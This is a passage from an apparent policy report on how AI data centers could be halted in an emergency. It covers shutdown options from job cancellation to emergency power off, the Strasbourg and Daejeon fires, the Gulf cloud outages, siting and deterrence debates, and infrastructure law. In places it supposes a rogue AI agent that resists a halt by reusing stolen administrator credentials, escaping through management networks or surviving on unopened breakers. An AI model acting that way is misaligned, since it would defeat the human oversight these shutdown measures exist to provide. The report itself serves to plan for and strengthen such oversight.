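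Regulators probably could not add such conditions under existing law. Utilities generally must serve lawful customers on terms that regulators approve. The Texas Legislature told the commission to write connection standards that support business development, limit the risk of building power lines for projects that never get built, and keep the grid reliable. A rule about dangerous AI would be hard to justify under any of these aims. FERC's October decision suggests that a federally regulated grid operator would also have trouble imposing such a rule on retail customers.

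City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives in Texas may have more freedom, because Senate Bill 6 bars the state utility commission from limiting their authority to set additional service requirements for large customers. A city with its own utility could perhaps test a shutdown condition before the state adopted one, although developers could respond by building in the next county.

Reliability is a serious objection to giving utilities another reason to disconnect large customers. A mistaken order or a false alarm could instantly remove a gigawatt of demand, and several such losses at once could destabilize the Texas grid. This is a good argument against relying on the breaker, but a weaker one against having the data center's operator shut it down in stages after warning grid authorities. A staged shutdown would disturb the grid less than the sudden disconnections that Virginia's data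 centers have made on their own.

Developers also have reason to worry about investment. A lender may hesitate to finance a site that officials could close for reasons unrelated to its electricity use, and a developer may have promised its tenants nearly perfect uptime. Based on Holbrook and colleagues' revenue estimate, a one-gigawatt data center would lose about $820 million in a three-day halt. One such halt in ten years would reduce its revenue over the decade by less than 0.1 percent. Vague criteria or political misuse could cost developers much more, so a workable condition would need a narrow trigger, a named authority and a quick way to appeal.

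Evidence from Texas suggests that developers will accept some risk of disconnection. After the state passed Senate Bill 6, ERCOT's largely speculative queue of large loads continued to grow, and AEP Texas signed large customers to contracts that comply with the law. But these customers accepted short interruptions during which they could run on backup power. Requiring them to shut off their backup too would be a much bigger demand, and some developers might build off-grid to avoid it, unless the permits for their power plants carried an equivalent condition.

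## How can a facility be shut down from the inside?

An operator can halt its own data center without waiting for a utility or court to act or for backup fuel to run out. Its staff control the network links, the building's breakers, the backup power and often the software. They can stop one AI job and leave everything else running, or cut all power to a room within seconds. An abrupt stop usually loses more data than a gradual one and makes the restart slower.

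### From ending a job to cutting all power

The table lists the operator's options, from the narrowest to the bluntest. The times are estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Option | Who acts | Likely time | Loss | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the job | Developer or cloud operator | Seconds to minutes | Work since the last checkpoint | Minutes |
| Isolate the network | Network staff | Minutes | All contact with users, while the chips keep computing | Minutes |
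| Switch off racks | Whoever runs the servers, or facility staff | Minutes to an hour | Contents of the servers' memory | Minutes to hours |
| Shut down halls in order | Facility staff and system administrators together | One to several hours | Every service in the halls, but little data | Hours to days |
| Emergency power off | Any authorized person at the switch | Seconds | Everything in memory, and perhaps some stored data and equipment | Hours to days, after an inspection |

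Large AI sites assign work to servers through a program called a scheduler. Canceling a job in the scheduler stops it and leaves the servers ready for other work. Schedulers often restart jobs that fail, so an administrator also has to block the account that submitted the job. These steps are enough if the staff know which job to stop and nobody else can submit it again. An AI system that had obtained an administrator's password could start a new job minutes later.

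Training is easier to interrupt than inference. Because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, losing a few servers usually stalls the whole run until the software brings in replacements. The copies of a finished model that answer requests run independently, so staff have to stop each one.

Network staff can isolate a system by blocking its traffic at the routers or unplugging the fibers. This is useful when an AI agent is doing harm elsewhere, and it preserves the contents of the servers' memory for investigators. But a large site has several outside connections, plus a separate management network that administrators use to control servers remotely. The AI system may be able to get out through the management network if it stays open, but once staff close it, someone has to go to the racks to do anything further.

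Operators normally start switching off a rack by shutting down each server's operating system. A small management computer inside each server stays on and can restart the server on a remote command. Opening the rack's breakers is more secure because it cuts power to that computer too. A rack with two power feeds needs both breakers open, and a rack with its own batteries keeps running until someone switches the batteries off or they run down.

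For an orderly shutdown of a whole hall, staff end the jobs, let the storage systems finish writing, and then turn off the servers, followed by the storage and network, and finally the cooling. A very large site also has to reduce its demand gradually to avoid disturbing the grid. A one-gigawatt campus that shed 50 megawatts a minute would need 20 minutes.

An emergency power off switch, usually wired directly to the breakers, cuts all power to a room, including backup, without first shutting down the equipment. This can corrupt files that are being written, and some equipment may not restart. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, but a customer's database in the same room may need repair. Operators tend to regard the switch as a hazard because pressing it by accident has the same effect, and many put it under a cover.

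### Three sources of power to cut

*Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by France's industrial accident investigators, BEA-RI, lists three steps for making a data center electrically safe: stopping the main supply, preventing the generators from running, and discharging the batteries. Losing the grid starts the generators automatically, so staff have to block that start before they cut the grid feed, and then deal with the batteries. A site with its own gas plant has a fourth power source to shut down.

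Stopping the computing takes less work than making the building safe for firefighters, who can't use hoses around live equipment. The grid, the generators and a central UPS all supply the servers through the same final stretch of cable, so opening a breaker there stops the servers even if everything upstream is still live. Someone could close the breaker again, so a lasting halt also requires locking it and controlling who has the key.

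Shutting down a large campus by hand can take hours because it has so many breakers. If each block of servers draws five megawatts, a one-gigawatt campus has 200 blocks, each with its own UPS units and generators. At five minutes per block, one team would take almost 17 hours, and ten teams would take under two. A central control connected to every block could shut down the campus in minutes, but a mistake at that control could also shut down the entire campus.

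Safety codes require some emergency disconnects, which mostly cut power to one room at a time. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt, covers computer rooms. It calls for a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in a room or zone, and a similar one for the dedicated cooling and ventilation. Authorized staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls easily in a fire. The disconnect must also cut off UPS batteries from the equipment they supply. NFPA 75, a fire-protection standard for computer rooms, also covers emergency disconnection.

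But a data center may have no such switch. Article 645 binds only owners who want to use the more flexible wiring methods it permits. It also waives the switch for rooms that must run continuously, including for business reasons, if they have smoke detection, fire suppression, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff always available to guide firefighters.

The code's rules for generators are closer to what a halt requires. Recent editions require generators above 15 kilowatts to have an emergency stop outside their room or enclosure. The stop must disable the starting circuits, and someone has to reset it by hand before the engine can run again. None of these rules requires a single switch for a whole site. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants, by contrast, commonly have standardized emergency shutdown systems.

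### The Strasbourg fire

On March 10, 2021, a fire destroyed one of the buildings at a Strasbourg data center run by the French cloud company OVH (now OVHcloud). BEA-RI, which investigated the fire, documented an attempt to cut all power to the site with unusual precision.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | Fire alarm in the building's electrical rooms |
| 12:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
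| 12:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
| 1:13 | OVH cuts backup power to the burning building |
| 1:28 | OVH cuts backup power to the other three buildings in use |
| 1:50 | The local network company opens the grid feed remotely |
| 2:14 | The burning building still has live current |
| About 2:30 | BEA-RI's estimate of when the site became electrically safe |
| 3:28 | No current left anywhere on the site |

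It therefore took about an hour and a half to make the site safe, and two and a half hours until the log recorded no current. By 2:30 the whole building was burning and the fire was spreading to neighboring buildings. BEA-RI lists the delay among the reasons the fire spread, along with the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a weak water supply.

The site had no main switch that anyone could easily reach in a fire. The nearest substations belonged to OVH, so the network company would not send its staff to operate them, and by the time its team arrived, the fire had made them too dangerous to approach. The network company had to cut the supply at its own substation upstream. Meanwhile, OVH's staff had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started automatically when the grid supply was cut. The batteries were the last source of power, and nobody on the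 scene knew how long they would last. BEA-RI estimates that they lasted about 20 minutes after the other sources were gone.

OVH had only a guard and two technicians on site that night, but colleagues on call soon joined in. The building was very small by today's standards. Data Center Dynamics describes it as a two-megawatt facility with room for 30,000 servers, while Colossus 2 has about 600 times as much IT power. Even so, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the height of the outage.

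A shutdown should be faster in an intact building, because staff can reach the switches. But the fire caused only the access problem. The automatic generators, the unknown battery life and the split ownership of the substations would have slowed a planned shutdown too, unless someone had prepared for them. BEA-RI concluded that an operator should be able to isolate a data center from the grid without outside help, and told OVH to write shutdown procedures for Strasbourg and practice them.

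OVH (2022) replied that it was introducing emergency procedures for cutting power quickly, and had revised its sites' electrical documents to make them easier for firefighters to follow. It was also working on remote switches for individual zones, so that cutting power to one part of a building would not affect customers elsewhere.

### The Daejeon fire

The second fire broke out on September 26, 2025, at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for South Korea's government. A lithium-ion battery ignited while workers were moving batteries out of a server room, a precaution prompted by a 2022 fire at another data center.

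The state audit agency later found that the workers had dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power and had not insulated the cable ends properly, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Officials had initially said that the workers shut off the power before disconnecting cables, according to The Korea Times (2025). The work had passed through illegal subcontracts to companies not registered for electrical construction. The data center had also turned down a fire safety inspection, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

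South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026) gives the official timeline of the fire in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, a paper on rebuilding the government's computer systems. It started at about 8:15 p.m., but the burning server room had power until 11:02. Staff shut down all the remaining systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. Firefighters put the fire out completely at 6 p.m. that day.

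Staff in Daejeon hesitated to cut the power, whereas people in Strasbourg wanted to cut it but struggled to do so. Under the data center's manual, staff were supposed to cut the room's power at the start. The audit found that they had not done so when firefighters arrived, and that they then asked the firefighters not to use water. Firefighters limited their use of water for fear of destroying national data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. The acting head of the fire agency told parliament that firefighters also had trouble getting the building's plans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025).

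The staff had good reason to fear a shutdown, because none of the service's systems had a running copy at another site that could take over immediately. An AI company whose customers depended on a single campus would face the same pressure to wait, so a written instruction to cut the power may not be enough.

The government first counted 647 affected systems and later 709. By the early count, the fire directly damaged 96, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. This took them three and a half hours, a rare measurement of how long an orderly shutdown of a large, mixed data center takes. A hall that runs a single AI job would probably take less time, because it has fewer separate systems and owners.

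Restarting took far longer than shutting down. Staff restored the cooling on the undamaged lower floors at 5:30 a.m. on September 28 and the network equipment at 11:25 a.m. They began bringing systems back at 8 p.m., almost 38 hours after the last one had shut down. Full recovery took 95 days. The auditors blamed part of the delay on the lack of a plan for which systems to restore first. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems were down for more than three weeks.

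Most of those 95 days were due to fire damage, soot and missing backups, so an AI campus would recover from an orderly shutdown much sooner. The 38 hours are a better guide, though probably still too high for an undamaged building.

The committee now wants every agency with a backup system to rehearse a real switchover at least once a year. Its model is Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning to test whether its backup site takes over. An AI company could test a shutdown similarly, one hall at a time, though it would lose some computing.

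### How long chips can run without cooling

Without cooling, servers can run for only a limited time, even with plenty of power. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) failed, and all three sets of the data center's chillers and water pumps stopped, even though each set was on a different UPS. The staff did not yet know why. They began shutting down computers to reduce the heat, and restarted them only after both power and cooling were back.

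Dense AI racks leave less time to react. In many of them, water or another liquid cools the chips by flowing through metal plates attached to them. Suppose the pumps stop while a chip is giving off 1,000 watts, and its plate and the liquid trapped in it absorb 400 joules for each degree Celsius they warm. The temperature would rise by roughly 2.5 degrees a second, using up a safety margin of 40 degrees in about 16 seconds.

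If the pumps keep working but the chillers fail, the liquid in the pipes absorbs the heat. A 120-kilowatt rack would warm 200 liters of water by 20 degrees Celsius in about two minutes and 20 seconds. A tank that provided 2,000 liters per rack would extend this to about 23 minutes. These figures are simplified because real systems differ in flow, volume and starting temperature, but they show why operators power the pumps from a UPS.

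Chips slow down as they approach their temperature limit and switch off if they get too hot, so a cooling failure at full load will usually stop most of the computing. Shutting off the cooling is still a poor way to halt a site, because chips that have slowed down give off less heat and may keep computing, while nearby storage drives and network equipment can be damaged. A hall running at a tenth of its normal load would also take about ten times as long to overheat.

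Staff who want an orderly halt should turn off the servers first and the cooling last. Emergency power off stops both at once, which is less dangerous for the chips than losing only the cooling, because they stop producing heat immediately. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* attributes the precautionary shutdown in Daejeon to the risk of further heat damage. The staff's decision to restore the cooling before restarting anything fits that explanation.

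### When the AI company is a tenant

In a colocation data center, the landlord and the tenant control different steps of a shutdown. Suppose an AI company rents a locked cage in a hall it shares with a bank and a hospital. Only the company can cancel a job or shut down its servers properly. The landlord can cut the cage's power by opening its breakers, and can often disconnect its outside network cables, because these usually run through a room that the landlord manages.

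The bank and the hospital may share the AI company's UPS and generators, so to shut down only the AI company's servers, the landlord has to cut the power closer to the company's cage. The landlord needs an accurate record of which breakers supply which racks, including the second feed. If a breaker is mislabeled, the landlord could shut down the hospital's servers and leave the AI system running. Separate switches for each zone, like those OVH described, reduce this risk if customers don't share zones.

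The landlord also has to know which tenant to cut off, but it can't see what its tenants' servers are running. If a tenant rents its servers to other companies, even the tenant may not know. An official who asked the landlord to stop a particular model would need the tenant's name and the location of its racks. In the Brown University scenario of a rogue agent in a colocation data center, finding those two facts could take longer than opening the breakers.

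The Daejeon center had a similar division, although everyone worked for the same government. The National Information Resources Service ran the building and the hardware, and each ministry ran its own software. People from one tenant agency told the committee's investigators that this left responsibilities unclear and that they had no single point of contact at the service.

A commercial landlord has another reason to hesitate, because cutting a customer's power could breach its uptime guarantee. Contracts commonly let a landlord cut power to protect people or the building, but those terms may not cover a dangerous AI system that threatens neither directly.

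Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever orders a shutdown needs a way to verify it, and the landlord's electricity meters provide one even if the landlord knows nothing about the software. A cage with every server off draws almost no power. If the tenant has only canceled its jobs, the idle servers still draw a substantial amount, which could make it hard to tell whether a single rack is still running a copy of the model.

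## How does nearness to people change the options?

Being near people makes a data center easier to halt in some ways and harder in others. A halt can affect outsiders beyond the bank and the hospital that share a hall with an AI company. Homes may depend on the same substation, residents may breathe exhaust from the site's generators, and shops miles away may need its servers to take payments. A city also has electricians, police and inspectors nearby.

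### Who shares the wires

Suppose a city substation receives power from one transmission line and sends it out on six cables, each with its own breaker. Two cables run to a 30-megawatt data center, and the other four supply 15,000 homes. The utility can cut grid power to the data center alone by opening the breakers on its two cables. Opening the breaker on the incoming line would also cut power to the homes.

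A smaller data center may share a cable with a clinic and an apartment block. No breaker at the substation can then cut power to the data center alone, so someone has to open a switch at the site. City data centers also often pay for a second feed from another substation. If they do, shutting off the first substation would cut power to the neighbors but leave the data center on the grid. Even without a second feed, backup power can keep a data center running, as it did in London in 2025 when an outage closed Heathrow but nearby data centers stayed on.

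A very large campus usually has its own transmission lines and substation. The utility can open the breakers at the far ends of those lines without cutting off any homes, although it first has to check that no other customer takes power from them. This is possible because of the campus's size more than its distance from people. A gigawatt campus at the edge of a city needs the same kind of connection, because neighborhood cables could not carry its load.

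An official who orders a disconnection therefore needs to know which breakers isolate the site and who else would lose power when they open. The utility already has this information and could write it down for emergency officials when the site connects to the grid.

### How quickly people can get there

Distance doesn't matter when a developer cancels a job remotely, and it matters little when a utility can open its breakers from a control room. People have to travel to the site when the remote controls fail, when someone must lock a breaker open or inspect the data halls, or when the owner refuses to cooperate.

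Fire service targets give a rough idea of how emergency response differs between urban and rural areas. NFPA 1720, a US standard for fire departments that rely mostly on volunteers, has set a target of 15 firefighters within 9 minutes in urban areas and 6 within 14 minutes in rural ones. For places at least 8 miles from a fire station, it set no fixed time because driving times vary too much.

Police in remote areas also have long distances to cover, and they have fewer officers. Shackelford County, Texas, the site of Stargate Frontier, has only about 3,000 residents. If the owner resisted an order to stop, a sheriff's office sized for that population would probably have to wait for state officers before it could secure the site.

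In a halt that the owner supports, the number of staff on shift matters more than the distance to the nearest town. If a one-gigawatt campus had 200 blocks to shut down by hand at five minutes each, three teams on a night shift would need about five and a half hours. If seven more teams arrived after 15 minutes, the job would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes. If those teams lived an hour away, it would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The longer drive adds only about half an hour because the first three teams keep working during it.

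A 30-megawatt city building would have about six such blocks, so a single team could finish in half an hour. Specialists, such as the contractor who maintains the building's UPS, are also more likely to be nearby, whereas they may have to fly to a remote campus.

If a halt is to last for months, inspectors can plan their travel, and distance matters mainly because it adds to the cost. Distance is a bigger problem for surprise inspections, or when officials need someone in the building the same night.

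### Diesel, gas and batteries next door

If a utility disconnects a data center and its owner keeps computing on diesel generators, people nearby are exposed to the exhaust. US emissions standards for large emergency generators allow up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, a 100-megawatt site would emit 640 kilograms an hour, or about 31 metric tons in two days. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, so the same emissions are more serious in a city than in open country.

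Federal rules let emergency generators run for as long as an emergency lasts, but generally cap testing and other non-emergency use at 100 hours a year. A regulator might have to decide, with the generators already running, whether a deliberate disconnection counts as an emergency. Local permits can set tighter limits on hours or fuel. Governments can set such limits aside in a grid emergency, as the Energy Department did in January 2026.

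Neighbors can also enforce the limits by suing. A plaintiff in a US federal court usually has to show a personal injury, which is easier for people who live near the engines. An isolated campus has fewer potential plaintiffs, so its owner may be able to run backup power for longer before anyone objects.

On-site gas plants raise a problem similar to that of the shared substation. If a plant and nearby homes take gas from the same main, the supplier has to close the valve on the plant's own branch. Closing the main would also cut off heating and cooking in the homes, and technicians would have to visit each one to restore service safely. A remote campus is more likely to have its own pipeline.

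Large lithium-ion batteries can release toxic gas if they burn, and firefighters may have to evacuate the surrounding streets. Staff can halt a data center by shutting down the servers, isolating the batteries and leaving them in place. This avoids dismantling or moving the batteries, which is how the Daejeon fire began.

The safest way to halt a data center for its neighbors is therefore for the operator to shut down the servers before the utility cuts the power, so that the backup generators have little left to run. If the utility acts alone in a built-up area, the generators start, keeping the AI system running and polluting the neighborhood.

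### The services that would fail

Inference benefits more than training from being near users, partly because this saves bandwidth, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Data centers in cities are therefore more likely to support services people need immediately, such as hospital records or bank payments.

If a training campus stopped, its developer would lose time and money, but perhaps few people outside the company would notice that day. If a city colocation building stopped, the harm would depend on how well each tenant had prepared. A bank with a running copy of its systems elsewhere might lose a few seconds, while a clinic with no copy might have to go back to paper.

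A data center's distance from people is only a rough guide to how much they depend on it. A hospital can rely on a server 1,000 kilometers away, and a remote campus can gain millions of users if it switches from training to inference. To know whom a halt would hurt, officials need a list of the services that run at the site, showing which ones can move elsewhere.

### Cloud outages in the Gulf

The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 showed what happens to such services when several sites in one area stop without warning. Amazon eventually said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility.

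Amazon reported that the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power, and led to water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). It did not disclose whether any staff were injured (Tech Newsday, *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*, 2026). Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

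Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate data centers that can back one another up after a local fire or power failure. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had spread their systems across zones in the same region had planned for the loss of one zone, and many of their plans failed.

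Recovery took far longer than the first updates suggested. On April 30, Amazon said that both regions still could not support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In mid-September, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. By then, it was describing damage to multiple zones in Bahrain that exceeded what its services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

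*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

A lawful halt would be much less harmful because it leaves the buildings and stored data intact. But customers would face the same problem in the first hours, and those without a copy in another region would have nowhere to move their services. An authority planning to halt every data center in a city would have to assume that backup plans limited to that city would fail. The customers who recovered also show that a well-prepared service can survive the loss of its building, which is good for a bank but unhelpful if the service is the dangerous AI.

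### The case for remote sites in a conflict between states

Building data centers far from people might also reduce the number hurt if a rival state attacked one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes this idea. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

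The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that controlled it alone could dominate all others, so rivals would watch one another's progress and sabotage any project that came too close. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks. If every state expected this, none would dare to race ahead. This standoff is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

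Threatening to attack a data center is extremely dangerous if the attack would kill thousands of people and start a larger war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that this is the reason for the proposal to build data centers in rural areas, where an attack would cause fewer civilian casualties. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists a similar recommendation for supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. By that standard, a rural campus would be badly placed if it shared a substation with a military base.

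Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, using the United States and China as the example. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, but Delaney finds the logic fairly strong and still thinks the full sequence probably won't happen.

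Many critics doubt the threat is credible. Michael Mazarr of RAND points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect an attack to achieve too little, because a state could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). They also see no clear point at which a rival should act, since AI progress comes in many small steps.

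Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that frontier training will remain vulnerable for some time because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and add that deterrence can work even when the line is somewhat vague. They think much of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a project needs.

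These replies leave open whether remote siting would help. It would help most if dangerous training took place at isolated campuses and everyday services ran elsewhere, so that a rival could tell the two apart. But companies can run both at one campus and switch chips between them. The AI Frontiers commentary expresses doubt that either country could distinguish a threatening project from ordinary AI services accurately and in time.

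If an attack would harm fewer people, it could also become more likely. A leader who would never strike a data center beside a city might consider striking one on an empty plain. Supporters of MAIM could answer that a threat has to be believable to deter anyone, and that a successful threat never has to be carried out. Whether remote siting saves lives therefore depends on how much it raises or lowers the number of attacks, as well as on how many people live nearby. The Gulf strikes do not settle this, because they were part of a war already under way and Amazon published no casualty figures.

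Mazarr prefers to protect AI infrastructure by dispersing, concealing and hardening it, alongside formal promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a more resilient AI industry. Either approach would make a rival's attack less effective, but dispersal and concealment would also leave a country's own emergency officials with more sites to stop and make those sites harder to find. A few large, visible campuses would be easier to halt, wherever they were.

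### A city building and a remote campus compared

The table compares a typical 30-megawatt colocation building in a city with a one-gigawatt campus far from any large town. It assumes that the campus has a grid connection and mainly trains models for one developer.

| | City colocation building | Remote campus |
|---|---|---|
| Grid disconnection | Affects only the site if it has its own cables; a wider cut also darkens homes | Affects only the site, but the grid suddenly loses a gigawatt of demand |
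| Access | Police and technicians are often minutes away | Help may be an hour or more away |
| Shutdown by hand | About half an hour for one team | Almost 17 hours for one team, under two for ten |
| Backup power | Diesel that pollutes a populated area | Little backup for some AI halls, or a gas plant with few neighbors to object |
| Finding the AI system | The landlord may not know which tenant runs it | One developer uses most of the servers |
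| Dependent services | Possibly hospitals, banks and shops | Few, unless the campus also runs inference |
| Attack by a rival state | More civilians at risk | Fewer civilians at risk, but much more computing lost at once |

The city building is quicker to reach and takes far less work to shut down, so it is easier to halt when its owner cooperates and everyone knows which racks to stop. If officials have to force a halt, the campus is easier because it has a separate grid connection and fewer bystanders, provided that it has no large power plant of its own.

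Most of these differences do not depend on distance. A large campus near a city can have its own transmission lines, a single main user and little backup power, and still have police and engineers close by. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which has no backup for its AI chips, comes close to that combination. A small remote data center with many tenants and full backup generators would have the disadvantages of both urban and remote sites.

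## Does protecting data centers as critical infrastructure make them harder to stop?

Hospitals and banks depend on data centers, so governments have begun to protect them as critical infrastructure, alongside power stations and waterworks. The rules push owners to keep their computers running through faults, attacks and power cuts, which makes the computers harder to stop in a crisis. But the rules can also give officials a way to find out who runs each site and to inspect it, which would help them carry out a halt.

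### What the status brings

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Its data centers have a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone should exceed that by 2028.

The designation brought government help but no legal duties. Ministers promised data centers a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies and coordinated help from the emergency services. Critical status can also affect a site's electricity supply. In a long shortage, Britain's emergency code lets some essential sites apply for protection from rotating power cuts, and utilities tend to reconnect critical customers first after a blackout. If an official had the power cut to a protected data center, they would have to make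 sure the utility's staff did not restore it as a matter of routine.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add legal duties for data centers whose computers normally draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026. One megawatt supplies about eight of today's AI racks, so the lower threshold would cover even small colocation sites. A company running its own AI on 9 megawatts, enough for 75 racks, would be exempt. Sites run by the intelligence services or handling secret government data would also be exempt.

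Operators would have to manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on, and limit the effects of incidents so that the service continues. The law firm Gowling WLG expects this to include redundancy and recovery planning. Operators would also have to report serious incidents, including near misses. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a first report would be due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, and operators would have to tell affected customers. An operator that deliberately halted its site would probably have to report that too, because the halt would interrupt the service.

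The factsheet justifies these duties by citing a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers serving the same hospital trust failed, so neither could take over from the other. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals stopped working.

The bill's most useful provision for a halt is a register of operators. They would have to give their contact details to Ofcom, which already regulates British telecommunications, within three months of designation and report any change within seven days, according to a minister in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Ofcom could also inspect sites, enter premises and interview staff. Ten operators control about two thirds of Britain's working capacity, so a short contact list would reach most of it. But many of these operators are landlords, so officials would still have to find the right tenant.

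The bill was still not law in early December 2026. It entered Parliament in November 2025 and passed the Commons in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to it on December 7. A Lords committee had complained that the bill's "scope is limited", Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. In October, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

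Singapore has gone further. Its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require licenses for about two thirds of the country's 70 data centers, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator will be able to fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of their turnover in the country.

### Redundancy and the emergency stop

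Engineers protect a data center by removing single points of failure, the parts whose breakdown would stop the whole site. This works against anyone who wants to halt the site, because they need either one control that stops everything or a short, known list of controls that together do so.

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus has 200 blocks of servers with two power feeds each, and each feed has a breaker that opens on command 99 percent of the time. Of the 400 breakers, about four would stay closed, keeping about four blocks running. At five megawatts each, these blocks could power more than 160 AI racks, enough to run many copies of a trained model.

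Engineers could largely fix this by adding a second breaker to each feed, in line with the first. A feed would then stay live only if both breakers failed to open, a chance of one in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Across 400 feeds, the chance that at least one stayed live would be about 4 percent. The servers would lose little protection, because a breaker that opened by mistake would cut only one of a block's two feeds. A site can therefore have backup power and still have a backup way to shut it off. The British duties concentrate on continuity, so an operator could comply with them without building the backup shutoff.

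### How a refinery shuts itself down

Refineries and chemical plants have long been both protected and stoppable. They use safety instrumented systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI kill switches.

A plant might have a vessel that could burst if its pressure rose too high. The plant's ordinary controls keep the pressure near 20 bar by adjusting a valve on the feed pipe. Three separate sensors also measure the pressure and send their readings to a dedicated safety computer, which compares each reading with a fixed limit, such as 30 bar. If at least two readings exceed the limit, the computer cuts the current to a small electric valve. This releases the compressed air holding open a second valve on the feed pipe, and a spring forces that valve shut. It stays shut until an operator finds the cause and resets the valve by hand.

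The safety computer works separately from the ordinary controls, so a fault in them doesn't disable the shutdown. The shutdown valve closes, which is its safe state, if the power is cut, a wire breaks or air pressure is lost.

Using three sensors and requiring two to agree reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. If each sensor has a 1 percent chance of reading falsely high at a given moment, the chance of a false alarm falls from 1 percent with one sensor to about 0.03 percent. The same arithmetic applies to sensors that miss a real rise in pressure. But this assumes the sensors fail independently, and one blocked pipe that feeds all three could make them fail at once.

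The last requirement is testing, because a shutdown valve that stands open for years can jam without anyone noticing until it has to close. Engineers estimate the average chance that it will fail when needed by multiplying half its yearly failure rate by the number of years between tests. For a valve that jams once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance is about 1 percent if staff test it every year and about 10 percent if they test it every ten years. IEC 61511, the international standard for such shutdown systems, grades them by this probability. Systems in the lowest grade may fail up to once in 10 demands, and those in the third grade no more than once in 1,000.

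Many nuclear reactors use the same principle. Electromagnets hold control rods above the core, and when the current stops, the rods drop and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel continues to give off heat, so a reactor needs reliable power for cooling long after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

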